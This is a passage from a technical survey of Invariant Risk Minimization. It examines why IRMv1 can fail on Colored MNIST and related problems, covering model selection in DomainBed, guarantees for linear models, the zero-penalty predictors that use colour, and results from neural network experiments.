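To remove this advantage, Kamath and colleagues looked at the whole spread of results from 100 repetitions with random settings. With squared loss on the original Colored MNIST problem, IRMv1 clearly outperformed ERM at test, though it did not quite reach the ideal loss of 0.375. They then selected a network without using the test data, by taking the one with the lowest IRMv1 objective in the training environments, with λ fixed at one million. Although IRMv1 had produced better networks, the one selected this way had a test loss notably above 0.5, the loss of always predicting zero.

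Researchers usually choose settings by validation, which means setting aside some training data and keeping the model that is most accurate on it. This works against IRM here, because a colour-only classifier scores 85% on validation data from the two training environments combined, while a digit-only classifier scores 75%. Judging each model by its worse training environment does not change the order, because the colour-only classifier still scores 80% there.

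The formulas for a and q show how misleading validation can be. Some classifiers always predict the class that digit and colour both indicate when the two agree (a = 1), and follow the digit in a share q of the cases where they conflict. These classifiers have a training accuracy of 0.85 − 0.1q and a test accuracy of 0.1 + 0.65q. Among them, each percentage point gained in training accuracy lowers test accuracy by 6.5 points, so validation picks the one that does worst after the reversal.

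Choosing the model whose accuracy changes least between the training environments would rule out the colour-only classifier, whose accuracy changes by ten points. But it would not separate the digit-only classifier, whose accuracy does not change at all, from a model that ignores its input and is right 50% of the time in both environments. Any useful rule therefore has to weigh stability against accuracy, and deciding how much weight to give each raises the same difficulty as choosing λ.

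A separate validation environment could help, even if colour's correlation with the label were not reversed there. The digit is a more accurate predictor than colour wherever colour's flip rate is above 0.25, so labelled data from an environment with a flip rate of 0.3 would be enough to choose between the two classifiers. The experimenter would still have to find such an environment, and could then also train on its data.

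### DomainBed and the reversed environment

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) made the largest early comparison of selection rules in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They used DomainBed, a set of tests, to compare nine training methods on seven image datasets. Both also co-wrote the original IRM paper. For each method they drew 20 random combinations of settings, and they repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They tested on each environment of a dataset in turn, training the networks on the others.

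They compared three ways of choosing among the 20 combinations:

- Training-environment validation keeps the network with the highest accuracy on data set aside from the training environments.
- Leave-one-out validation trains with one of the training environments missing, measures accuracy on the missing one, and repeats this for each of them. It keeps the settings with the best average and retrains on all the training environments.
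- Oracle selection uses labelled data from the test environment. Each network gets one evaluation, at the end of its training.

| Selection rule | Method | Test at β = 0.1 | Test at β = 0.2 | Test at β = 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | ERM | 72.7% | 73.2% | 10.0% | 52.0% |
| Training environments | IRMv1 | 72.0% | 73.2% | 10.1% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-out | ERM | 46.0% | 46.6% | 10.0% | 34.2% |
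| Leave-one-out | IRMv1 | 49.3% | 49.5% | 10.0% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | ERM | 72.3% | 73.1% | 30.0% | 58.5% |
| Oracle | IRMv1 | 72.7% | 72.8% | 65.2% | 70.2% |

Only the column for β = 0.9 corresponds to the 2019 experiment. The other two are easier for ERM because the training data include the reversed environment. For example, when the test environment has β = 0.1, the training flip rates are 0.2 and 0.9, which average 0.55. Colour is therefore almost uncorrelated with the label in the pooled data, and ERM learns the digit. The average of 52% comes from scores of about 73% in two environments and 10% in the third, rather than from guessing in all three.

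With training-environment validation, IRMv1 got 10.1% on the reversed environment, the accuracy a colour-only classifier would get. All nine methods scored between 10.0% and 10.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) note that most of their methods can match ERM because some settings, such as a penalty weight of zero, make them behave like it. This is a useful safeguard on many datasets, but when a correlation reverses, validation favours those settings because they give the highest accuracy in training.

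Leave-one-out validation tests each model on a new environment, but with only two training environments, each model trains on just one. The ERM solution for a single environment has no invariance penalty there, so in the two-bit model IRMv1 gives the same answer as ERM, and changing λ makes no difference. When β = 0.9 is the test environment, both training environments are ones where using colour still helps prediction, including the one held out for validation.

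This rule also does badly in the other two columns, probably because the reversed environment is now one of the two used for validation. A network that has learned to use colour in one environment is right only 10% or 20% of the time in the other, while a network that has learned almost nothing is right about half the time, so its settings look better. That would explain why the retrained networks score close to 50%.

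Only oracle selection, which uses test data, reproduces the 2019 result. IRMv1 reached 65.2% on the reversed environment, close to the original 66.9%, while ERM reached 30.0%. Oracle selection raised ERM's accuracy by 20 points, so some of the 50-point lead in the original table came from unequal selection. IRMv1 still leads ERM by 35 points when both methods use oracle selection, and the next best of the nine methods reached only 50.2%. The IRMv1 penalty reduces the use of colour, but neither of the rules that relied on training data selected the settings that made it work.

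Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider oracle selection a valid way to compare methods, because it requires access to the test environment. They argue that a method for new environments is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. The 2019 paper gave no such rule for Colored MNIST, and in 2021 Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose λ.

In DomainBed, no method beat ERM by more than one point on average across the seven datasets. IRMv1 averaged 66.0% against ERM's 67.0% with training-environment validation, and 69.2% against 68.9% with oracle selection. IRMv1's lead with oracle selection comes entirely from Colored MNIST. Over the other six datasets, IRMv1 averages 69.0% and ERM averages 70.7%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets in which the environment affects how images relate to labels. In the others,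 it probably changes only what the images look like.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that popular benchmarks rarely contain a harmful shift in spurious correlations. The "accuracy on the line" in their title refers to benchmarks on which models that do better in the training environments also do better at test. On Colored MNIST, higher training accuracy goes with lower test accuracy. ERM's strong average in DomainBed is therefore good evidence for using it where the relation between inputs and labels stays much the same, but weak evidence about what happens when a correlation reverses.

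## What is guaranteed when the model is linear?

A network trained with IRM can fail on Colored MNIST because IRM's constraint allows a predictor that uses colour, or because training fails to find one that doesn't. With linear models, we can study the constraint separately from training, because we can solve for every predictor that satisfies it. We can also work out how many training environments are needed to rule out several spurious features at once.

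### The theorem of 2019

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear regression. In their setting, Y is a fixed linear function of some invariant features, plus noise independent of them. The data also contain spurious features, whose correlations with the noise and with the invariant features can vary between environments. The model's d inputs are linear mixtures of both kinds of feature, and a linear function of the inputs can recover the invariant features. The representation Φ is a matrix whose rank r is the number of independent input directions it keeps.

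Suppose that Φ satisfies IRM's constraint in every training environment. The theorem says that if there are more than

d − r + d/r

training environments, and they are in general position, then Φ satisfies the constraint in every possible environment and the resulting predictor is the invariant one.

General position means that at any linear predictor other than the invariant one, the gradients of the environments' risks span more than d − r independent directions. If a classifier on top of Φ is optimal in some environment, Φ must have discarded the direction of that environment's gradient, since otherwise the classifier could use it to lower the risk. But Φ has rank r, so it discards only d − r independent directions and cannot discard all the gradients unless the predictor is the invariant one. Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that, with this many environments, general position fails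 only on a set of measure zero.

The number of environments needed depends heavily on the rank of the representation. With ten inputs, a representation of rank 10 needs two environments, one of rank 5 needs eight, and one of rank 1 needs 20. A representation that discards spurious features cannot have full rank, and the theorem does not determine the rank of the IRM solution. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore argue that the theorem motivates the objective but guarantees nothing about its solution. They also point out that the theorem does not cover cases with fewer environments than it requires.

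Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic. Their experiments with linear data used ten invariant features, ten spurious features and three training environments. The theorem would require 13 environments for a representation of rank 10, yet IRMv1 recovered the true coefficients more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction in all eight variants of the problem. So three environments are sometimes enough, and it would be useful to know when.

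### A worked example with two environments

Rosenfeld and colleagues answer this for a classification problem in which the label y is +1 or −1. Given the label, the invariant features are Gaussian with mean yμ_c, which is the same in every environment. The spurious features are Gaussian with mean yμ_e and variance σ_e², which both depend on the environment. The inputs are again a linear mixture of these features, the features can be recovered from them, and data is unlimited. A reversal is a change in the sign of μ_e.

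Suppose a single Gaussian feature has mean m for label +1 and −m for label −1, with variance v in both cases. If the labels are equally common, the log-odds of label +1 when the feature has the value h are 2mh/v. The best classifier therefore multiplies the feature by 2m/v, so one classifier is optimal in two environments whenever m/v is the same in both, even if the feature itself isn't invariant.

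Suppose that all variances are 1, and that there is one invariant feature with mean 1 and two spurious features with means (2, 1) in one training environment and (1, 2) in the other. Each spurious feature alone violates IRM's constraint, because its best weight is 4 in one environment and 2 in the other. Their sum, divided by √2 to keep its variance at 1, satisfies the constraint because its mean is 3/√2 ≈ 2.12 in both environments.

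A representation that keeps the invariant feature and this combined feature satisfies the constraint, and its best classifier is

2 × (invariant feature) + 4.24 × (combined feature).

| Environment | Means of the spurious features | Mean of the combined feature | Its best weight | Accuracy of this classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | (2, 1) | 2.12 | 4.24 | 99.0% |
| Training | (1, 2) | 2.12 | 4.24 | 99.0% |
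| Reversed | (−2, −1) | −2.12 | −4.24 | 6.8% |

A classifier that uses only the invariant feature is 84.1% accurate in every environment. IRM still selects the classifier that uses the combined feature, because both classifiers satisfy the constraint and the combined feature lowers the training loss.

ERM learns the same linear classifier here. Swapping the two spurious features swaps the two environments and leaves the pooled data unchanged, so ERM gives both features the same weight. The best classifier with equal weights on these features is the one above. Increasing the penalty weight λ would make no difference, because the penalty on this classifier is already zero.

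A third training environment can remove this solution. If its spurious means are (1, 1), the combined feature has a mean of 1.41 there and its best weight is 2.83 instead of 4.24, so the solution violates the constraint. The argument below shows that no other combination of the two spurious features satisfies it either. The third environment does not need to contain a reversal or even be difficult, since the old classifier would still be right 95.6% of the time in this one. But its means must not lie on the line through (2, 1) and (1, 2). At (3, 0), for example, the combined feature again has a mean of 2.12, so the unwanted solution still satisfies the constraint.

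### How many environments are enough?

The same reasoning works for any number of spurious features. Suppose a linear predictor satisfies the constraint and outputs the log-odds of the label, and let u be the list of its weights on the spurious features. If the output has mean m for one label, −m for the other, and variance v, then the log-odds given an output h are 2mh/v. These must equal h, so 2m = v in every environment.

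If the spurious features have the same variance in every environment, v is constant, so m cannot change either. The only part of m that could vary is u·μ_e, the contribution of the spurious features. The weights u must therefore be perpendicular to every difference between two environments' means. In the example, the difference is (1, −1), which still allows equal weights on the two features. The third environment adds the difference (0, −1), and only u = 0 is perpendicular to both. In general, E environments give at most E − 1 independent differences, so with d_s spurious features, it takes at least d_s + 1 environments to force u = 0.

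The theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues has two parts, which meet at this threshold:

- If E is greater than d_s, and the environments satisfy certain non-degeneracy conditions, every linear representation that satisfies the constraint and has a non-zero classifier ignores the spurious features. The best invariant predictor is then the optimum of the IRM problem.
- If E is at most d_s, and the environments' means are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features, and has a lower training risk than the best invariant predictor. The optimum then depends on spurious features.

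The second part uses a combination p of the spurious features for which p·μ_e is proportional to σ_e², which makes m/v the same in every environment. Finding p means solving one linear equation per environment in d_s unknowns, so a solution exists as long as there are no more environments than spurious features. The risk falls because adding the combined feature to the invariant ones can only give the classifier more information.

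A predictor can satisfy the IRM constraint without using any invariant feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists when E is at most d_s, and that it is more accurate than the best invariant predictor in every training environment where the combined feature separates the labels well enough. In the example above, the combined feature alone is right 98.3% of the time in training and 1.7% of the time after the reversal.

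They also tested the threshold on simulated data with three invariant and six spurious features. The invariant features allowed an accuracy of 71.9%, while the spurious ones allowed almost perfect accuracy until the test data reversed their means. With up to six training environments, IRM generally performed about the same as ERM and failed badly after the reversal. With seven or more, its accuracy on the reversed data came close to that of the best invariant predictor. Training was unstable, though, and often ended at the ERM solution unless they tuned λ and the learning rate carefully.

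The threshold is slightly too optimistic when variances differ between environments. One of the non-degeneracy conditions requires a certain ratio of means and variances to differ between at least two environments, but with exactly d_s + 1 environments the ratio is always the same. The theorem therefore says nothing about that case, and its conclusion can fail there. Suppose that there is one spurious feature, with mean 2 and variance 3 in one environment and mean 1 and variance 1 in the other, and one invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1. The feature

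1.207 × (invariant feature) + 0.5 × (spurious feature)

has a mean equal to its variance in both environments (2.207 in the first and 1.707 in the second), so the same classifier is optimal in both. It is right 93.1% and 90.4% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the invariant feature alone, but its accuracy drops to 55.5% if the spurious mean in the first environment changes from 2 to −2. Barring coincidences, one further environment removes solutions of this kind.

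Regression has similar exceptions. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, describe a case in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. X₂ is 0.5 Y plus noise in one environment and 2 Y plus noise in the other. With the variances they choose, a regression of Y on X₂ alone has a coefficient of 0.4 in both environments, so the effect passes the invariance test just as the cause does. The mean squared error is 0.5 in both environments when X₁ is the predictor, and 0.8 and 0.2 when X₂ is, so the average training loss is the same. But if X₂ became −2 Y plus noise, the error of the X₂ predictor would be 3.4.

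*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) shows that any set of variables is invariant if it contains all the direct causes of Y and nothing that Y affects directly or indirectly. Invariance alone therefore identifies the direct causes only as the smallest such set. This ambiguity matters little for prediction, because the extra variables add nothing once the direct causes are known.

IRM still needs many environments when the Gaussian model is made less simple. In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) let the correlations among spurious features vary between environments, which gives a learner more evidence about which features are unstable. But when there are no more environments than spurious features, IRM still has a solution that uses spurious features alone. A different method, which matches the distribution of features across environments, needs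 a number of environments that grows only logarithmically with d_s. IRM's constraint compares only expected labels, so it does not use the extra information in the data.

In practice, a dataset may have thousands of spurious features but come from only a handful of hospitals or countries, so Rosenfeld and colleagues think it is unlikely to cover enough environments. The guarantee also depends on linearity, since they prove that nonlinear models can fail even with many environments.

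### Tests on small linear problems

Several of the original authors of IRM later tested the method on problems of this size. Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, designed three problems, each with five invariant features, five spurious features and three training environments by default. The test data shuffle the spurious features at random between examples, so their correlation with the label vanishes instead of reversing. As a benchmark, an oracle trains on data in which the spurious features are already shuffled. These are the average test errors over the three environments:

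| Problem | ERM | IRMv1 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression from causes and effects (mean squared error) | 13.4 | 11.2 | 10.4 |
| Cows and camels (share of mistakes) | 42% | 45% | 0% |
| Small invariant margin (share of mistakes) | 48% | 49% | 0% |

IRMv1 comes close to the oracle only on the regression problem, which is a larger version of the 2019 example in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. It has fewer environments than spurious features, so why does IRMv1 succeed? The reason is that, as in the smaller example, the environments differ only in σ_e², the variance of both the causes and the noise in Y, while the noise in the effects keeps a variance of 1. For a linear predictor f with weights b on the effects, the derivative in IRMv1's penalty is therefore

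E_e[f(X)²] − E_e[f(X) Y] = σ_e² Q + |b|²,

where Q depends on the predictor's weights but not on the environment. If this is zero for two different values of σ_e², both Q and |b|² must be zero. Two environments thus rule out every effect at once, however many there are. In line with this, Aubin and colleagues found that adding spurious features did not harm IRMv1 on this problem.

The small-invariant-margin problem is a case of the Gaussian model with equal variances. The invariant features separate the two classes by a narrow margin, and the spurious features separate them by a wider one that differs between environments. In theory, IRM needs six environments when there are five spurious features, and three proved too few. When Aubin and colleagues increased the number of environments, IRMv1 approached the oracle's error at about six. It did equally well when they used a random rotation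 to mix the features, so it did not need the invariant features as separate inputs.

The cows-and-camels problem is also difficult because the animal features, which determine the label exactly, are a hundred times smaller than the background features. A linear model needs very large weights to use them, and gradient descent is slow to reach such weights. IRMv1 did slightly worse than ERM on this problem. Aubin and colleagues add that with enough spurious features, a model can fit the training data perfectly from the background alone, and a penalty based on training error may not detect this.

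### Finding the invariant features

A practical algorithm may be unable to find the invariant features even when the environments contain enough information to identify them. Gu and colleagues study a simple version of the task, in which an algorithm receives the exact covariances of all the variables in two environments. It must decide whether any set of variables predicts Y with the same non-zero regression coefficients in both. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The problem remains hard, in a slightly weaker technical sense, even when the invariant set can be identified from the data. The difficulty comes from the search for invariance, since an ordinary regression on the same covariances takes very little computation. However, the result applies to the worst case and to choosing among given variables, whereas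 IRM can also combine them.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, reach a similar conclusion from a different assumption. They consider a sparse prediction problem, in which a few variables among many predict Y. They assume that exhaustive search can find these variables from a moderate number of samples, but that no polynomial-time algorithm can. They then draw fresh samples of the problem for each environment and add one spurious variable, equal to Y times an environment-specific number, plus noise. Exhaustive search can still recover the invariant direction, but any polynomial-time algorithm that came close to it would also solve the original problem. The argument needs only two environments.

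The result's relevance to spurious correlations is less clear. The single spurious variable is easy to detect because its covariance with Y changes between environments. The difficulty lies in finding the variables that predict Y, which would be just as hard without the spurious variable. Zhou and colleagues present the result as conditional and do not claim that their assumption follows from the better-known hardness conjectures that motivate it.

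Their statistical results have more direct consequences for collecting data. They consider a linear model in which each spurious feature is a multiple of Y plus noise, and only the multiples differ between environments. If the multiples are the same everywhere, no amount of data can identify the invariant features. If they differ, let γ measure the largest difference in any one spurious feature. With k invariant dimensions among d inputs and n samples from each of E environments, the best achievable squared error in locating the invariant features is roughly proportional to

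k(d − k) / (n E γ²).

Halving γ therefore quadruples the number of samples needed to reach the same accuracy. There is also a critical sample size proportional to 1/γ². With far fewer samples than that, every method has a large error in the worst case.

The formula holds only if the environments differ in every spurious direction, and a large γ does not guarantee this. In the Gaussian example with means (2, 1) and (1, 2), each spurious feature changes by 1, but their sum does not change. To ensure variation in every direction, Zhou and colleagues require at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, the same number that Rosenfeld and colleagues found for classification. They note that fewer environments can be enough when the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

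In simulations with 20 features, four of them invariant, accuracy was the share of those four that an algorithm selected. At γ = 0.1 accuracy was 20%, no better than choosing at random, and at γ = 0.6 it was 100%. Increasing the sample size from 200 to 2,000 had a smaller effect, raising accuracy from 70% to 100%. The best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy.

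Fast methods can work well when the problem has more structure. Zhou and colleagues recommend a simple check, which is to compute each feature's correlation with the label in every environment and see how much it varies. In the Gaussian example, where IRM fails, this check would flag both spurious features with only two environments, because each feature's correlation with the label is 0.89 in one environment and 0.71 in the other. But the check depends on receiving the two features separately. If the inputs were their sum and their difference, the sum would have a correlation of 0.90 with the label in both environments and would pass.

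## Why can the penalty accept a predictor that uses colour?

In the Gaussian examples, IRM failed because there were too few environments. The two-bit model has only one spurious bit, and two environments are enough for IRM's original constraint to exclude it, but the scalar test in IRMv1 is weaker. Kamath and colleagues lower the digit's flip rate α from 0.25 to 0.1 and show that a predictor that uses colour then passes this test in every environment, even a reversed one. For some training flip rates, scalar IRM selects that predictor even with unlimited data, and has a higher loss than ERM after the reversal.

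### The predictors with zero penalty

The best predictors in this model change sign when both bits do, so two numbers specify each one. Let a be the output when digit and colour both point to +1, and b the output when the digit points to +1 and the colour to −1. A digit-only predictor has a = b, and the further apart a and b are, the more it uses colour.

With α = 0.1, digit and colour agree with probability 0.9 − 0.8β. Under half the squared error, the derivative in IRMv1's penalty is

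D(β) = (0.9 − 0.8β) a² + (0.1 + 0.8β) b² − (0.9 − β) a − (β − 0.1) b.

The first two terms are the average squared output, and the last two subtract the average product of output and label. Scalar IRM requires D(β) = 0 in each training environment. For any fixed a and b, D is a straight line in β, and a straight line that is zero at two points is zero everywhere. We can therefore forget the particular training environments and ask when the line has zero slope and passes through zero at β = 0.5. These two conditions are

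(a − b)(1 − 0.8(a + b)) = 0,

a² + b² = 0.8(a + b).

The first condition holds if a = b or if a + b = 1.25. If a = b, the second condition gives a = 0 or a = 0.8, which are the zero predictor and the digit-only predictor that IRM is meant to find. If a + b = 1.25, the second condition becomes a² + b² = 1, and the solutions are 0.956 and 0.294, in either order. So four predictors have zero penalty, and two of them use colour.

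The predictor with a = 0.956 and b = 0.294 can also be written as 0.625 X₁ + 0.331 X₂. It is not invariant, because its outputs do not match the expected labels, which change with the environment:

| Input, with the digit pointing to +1 | Output | Expected label at β = 0.2 | at β = 0.25 | at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour agrees | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 | 0 |
| Colour disagrees | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.5 | 0.976 |

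At β = 0.2, the output is slightly too large for the 74% of images on which the bits agree, which adds 0.74 × 0.956 × (0.956 − 0.946) ≈ 0.007 to the derivative. It is too small for the other 26%, which adds 0.26 × 0.294 × (0.294 − 0.385) ≈ −0.007, so the two contributions cancel. At β = 0.9 both errors are far larger, but their contributions are 0.164 and −0.164, which also cancel. The penalty would therefore be zero even if it were computed on labelled data from the reversed environment.

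*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) describes a different failure, in which the penalty is small in training but large at test because the model has overfitted the training environments. It concludes that the penalty gives little protection against spurious features. In the two-bit case there is no overfitting, and the penalty would not reveal the failure even at test.

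Huh and Baidya trace the problem to the two averages that the scalar test compares. Both can change with the environment, and requiring them to be equal does not keep either one fixed. For the predictor above, the average product of output and label falls from 0.698 at β = 0.2 to 0.235 at β = 0.9, and the average squared output falls by exactly the same amount.

The original constraint is stricter because it requires calibration in every environment: each output must match the average label of the examples that receive it. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) find that only the digit-only predictor and the constant predictor are calibrated in both training environments of the same two-bit problem.

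### Why Colored MNIST escapes

For a general flip rate α, the condition a + b = 1.25 becomes

a + b = 1/(1 − 2α),

while a² + b² = 1 stays the same. Two numbers whose squares add up to 1 cannot have a sum above √2, and their sum is √2 only when they are equal. The colour-using solutions therefore exist only if 1/(1 − 2α) is less than √2, which means

α < (2 − √2)/4 ≈ 0.146.

This agrees with the threshold of 0.1464 that Kamath and colleagues derive. By symmetry, the solutions also exist when α is above about 0.854, where the digit nearly always indicates the wrong label and is therefore just as informative.

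On the original benchmark, α = 0.25, so a + b would have to equal 2, which is impossible. The label noise that causes ERM to fail also happens to remove every unwanted solution of the scalar test. A version with cleaner labels would not have this protection, even though it looks easier.

The unwanted solutions appear when the digit's correlation with the label, 1 − 2α, exceeds 1/√2, or about 0.707. This correlation is 0.5 on Colored MNIST and 0.8 at α = 0.1. Huh and Baidya show that the problem also occurs without binary features. They study a regression problem in which the label is an angle, and each of two features equals that angle with some probability and is otherwise random. The invariant feature has a correlation of 0.75 with the label, just above the threshold. They again find four predictors with zero penalty: the invariant optimum, the zero predictor and two that use the spurious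 feature. One of those two has a lower training loss than the invariant optimum.

### The losses after a reversal

Passing the test is not enough for scalar IRM to select a predictor, which must also have the lowest training loss of those that pass. Kamath and colleagues use training environments with β = 0.2 and 0.25 and a test environment with β = 0.9. The losses are:

| Predictor | a | b | Loss at β = 0.2 | at β = 0.25 | at β = 0.9 |
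|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| IRM (digit only) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar IRM | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| The same two outputs, swapped | 0.294 | 0.956 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

(The published table gives 0.28 for ERM at test. ERM's outputs imply 0.30 at β = 0.9 and 0.28 at β = 0.8, but the ranking is the same with either figure.)

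Scalar IRM selects the third predictor because it has a lower training loss than the digit-only one. After the reversal, its loss is 0.38, more than twice the digit-only predictor's and clearly worse than ERM's. The predictor in the last row uses colour in the opposite direction and would do best after this particular reversal, but nothing in the training data favours it.

The two outputs that scalar IRM chooses are the same as those ERM would learn from a single environment with β ≈ 0.169, where colour is wrong about 17% of the time. In the training environments, colour is wrong 20% and 25% of the time. An ERM predictor fitted to one flip rate has D = 0 at that rate, but D usually changes with β. For the predictor fitted at 0.169, the slope of D with respect to β is zero, so D stays at zero and the predictor passes in every environment.

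This makes it possible to say when the failure occurs. With α = 0.1, three cases arise, depending on the average colour flip rate over the training environments:

- Below about 0.17, scalar IRM uses colour, but less than ERM does, so it loses less after a reversal.
- Between about 0.17 and 0.29, it uses colour more than ERM and loses more.
- Between about 0.29 and 0.5, the digit-only predictor has the lowest loss of the four, and scalar IRM selects it.

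Kamath and colleagues' average of 0.225 falls in the middle range. The result is a counterexample, but scalar IRM does worse than ERM only over a fairly narrow range of training data. It fails to remove colour over a wider range.

The failure also concerns the loss, not the accuracy. The first three predictors in the table all have positive a and b, so the sign of the output always follows the digit and each predictor is right 90% of the time in every environment. The reversal instead makes the size of the output misleading. Read as a probability, an output of 0.956 means a 98% chance that the label is +1, but after the reversal, images with that output have labels of +1 and −1 equally often. This would matter in a hospital that used a model's estimated risks to decide which patients to examine first, even if the model's yes-or-no answers were as accurate as before.

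Huh and Baidya argue that accuracy is a poor test of invariance and recommend reporting the loss as well. In the two-bit model, for example, any predictor that gives the digit more weight than the colour has the same accuracy in all environments, even if it uses colour.

### More environments and a larger penalty

In the Gaussian model, each additional environment could rule out further combinations of spurious features. Here a third environment with the same α rules out no more, because D is already zero at every β. Kamath and colleagues show that the failure can persist with any number of training environments.

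New environments can still change which predictor is selected by changing the training loss. Adding a reversed environment with β = 0.9 to the original two raises the average flip rate to 0.45, and the digit-only predictor then has the lowest training loss of the four. But ERM would learn nearly the same predictor from these data, with outputs of 0.833 and 0.761, because colour is almost useless on average.

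Increasing the penalty weight λ makes matters worse. The ERM predictor has derivatives of +0.0013 and −0.0013 in the two training environments, so its summed penalty is only about 0.0000035. To remove even this, training has to move towards one of the predictors that pass, and the nearest is the one that uses more colour. Minimising the IRMv1 objective over a and b gives these approximate results:

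| Penalty weight λ | a | b | Loss at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.946 | 0.396 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.955 | 0.308 | 0.37 |
| No limit (scalar IRM) | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.38 |

The effect is the opposite of that at α = 0.25, where a larger λ reduced the use of colour. An engineer who raised λ because the model still relied on colour would increase that reliance.

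No choice of λ makes the digit-only predictor the minimum of the objective. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022) point out in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* that another predictor has the same penalty and a lower loss, so its objective is lower at every λ. They conclude that tuning λ cannot solve the problem while the objective contains only the loss and the penalty.

Gradient descent could still end at the digit-only predictor, because for large λ every predictor with zero penalty lies at or near a local minimum. The usual way of training makes this unlikely, because the model is already near the ERM solution when λ rises. From there, the penalty falls steadily as the model relies more on colour. If a and b instead move together towards the digit-only predictor, keeping the pooled derivative at zero, the penalty rises by almost 40% before falling to zero there. The training loss also rises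 along this path.

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) find a similar obstacle in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*. They plot the objective for the two-bit problem and observe that it often rises along the path from the ERM solution to the invariant one. In Huh and Baidya's regression example, with λ = 50,000, the end point depended on where training started, and most runs did not reach the invariant optimum.

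### Logistic loss

Kamath and colleagues consider logistic loss as well as squared loss. Most of the argument still holds, because the derivative of the logistic loss is also linear in β when the outputs are fixed. A predictor that passes in two environments with the same α therefore passes in every environment with that α. But the outputs are now log-odds, and the equations for a and b have different solutions.

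The unwanted solutions exist only when the digit's correlation k = 1 − 2α satisfies k × artanh(k) > 1, where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. This holds when α is below about 0.083 or above about 0.917. With 10% noise (α = 0.1), the unwanted solution in the example above no longer exists, and only the zero predictor and the digit-only predictor pass.

The failure returns when label noise is 5%. The predictor that uses colour outputs log-odds of about 4.98 when the digit and colour bits agree and 0.90 when they conflict, which is what ERM would learn if the colour flip rate β were about 0.115. If the training flip rates are 0.13 and 0.17, scalar IRM selects this predictor. After a reversal to β = 0.9, its loss is about 0.52, compared with 0.44 for ERM and 0.20 for the digit-only predictor. Switching to logistic loss narrows the range of noise levels at which the failure can happen,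 but this helps less as the labels get cleaner.

### What neural networks do

Kamath and colleagues also trained networks on coloured digits with α = 0.1, repeating the comparison 100 times. The exact calculation predicts that IRMv1 should perform worse than ERM in this setting. IRMv1 lost the clear advantage it had on the original benchmark, but it was not clearly worse than ERM. It did perform worse than ERM when they used an architecture that separates colour from shape.

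One plausible reason is that such a network is closer to the two-bit model. An ordinary network also memorises some images, so it may never get near the predictors that the calculation compares. The difference in test loss is also small, with 0.30 for ERM and 0.38 for scalar IRM. The network results confirm that IRMv1 can stop helping when the labels are cleaner, but they are weaker evidence that it does more harm than ordinary training.

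Chen and colleagues used the same training flip rates. Over ten runs, ERM averaged 73.3% accuracy at test and IRMv1 76.8%, compared with 86.5% for their oracle and a theoretical best of 90%. IRMv1's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.2 points between runs, and was even more sensitive to λ and to the length of the initial ERM period than on the original benchmark. IRMv1's small lead does not contradict Kamath and colleagues. ERM and scalar IRM would both be 90% accurate in the exact model, so their shortfall from 90% comes from how the networks learn, and we cannot tell from accuracy which of the two relies more on colour.

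Huh and Baidya report both measures on a similar dataset, using logistic loss and colour flip rates of 0 and 0.2 in training and 0.9 in testing. They ran IRMv1 in two ways. The first adds the usual penalty with a rising λ. The second, the augmented Lagrangian method, keeps λ moderate and adds another term that grows while the constraint is violated, which enforces the constraint more reliably. Their oracle is a network trained on data in which colour is unrelated to the label.

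| Method | Training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.13 | 0.73 | 80% |
| IRMv1, usual penalty | 0.69 | 0.69 | 52% |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.17 | 0.47 | 91% |
| Oracle | 0.22 | 0.24 | 94% |

With the usual penalty, training often ended at the zero predictor, whose logistic loss is 0.69 everywhere. With the better solver, IRMv1 was only three points less accurate than the oracle, but its test loss was almost twice as high. Its training loss was below the oracle's, which is unlikely for a network that ignores colour, so the solver had found a predictor that still used colour. That predictor nevertheless did much better than ERM. This agrees in direction with the two-bit calculation, because the training flip rates average 0.1, which is low enough for scalar IRM to use colour less than ERM does.

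(Huh and Baidya give the label noise as 10%, but no predictor that ignores colour could then be more than 90% accurate on average. The oracle's accuracy and loss suggest noise of about 6%, which is below the threshold for logistic loss.)

The same pattern appeared on images made of two overlapping waves, where the network had to predict an angle. The broad wave's direction was the invariant feature, and the fine wave's direction was the spurious one. IRMv1 with the better solver had a squared error of 0.23 in training and 0.62 at test. The oracle's error was 0.46 in both, and ERM's rose from 0.16 to 1.37. The fine wave's correlation with the label vanished at test but did not reverse.

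### When both predictors are invariant

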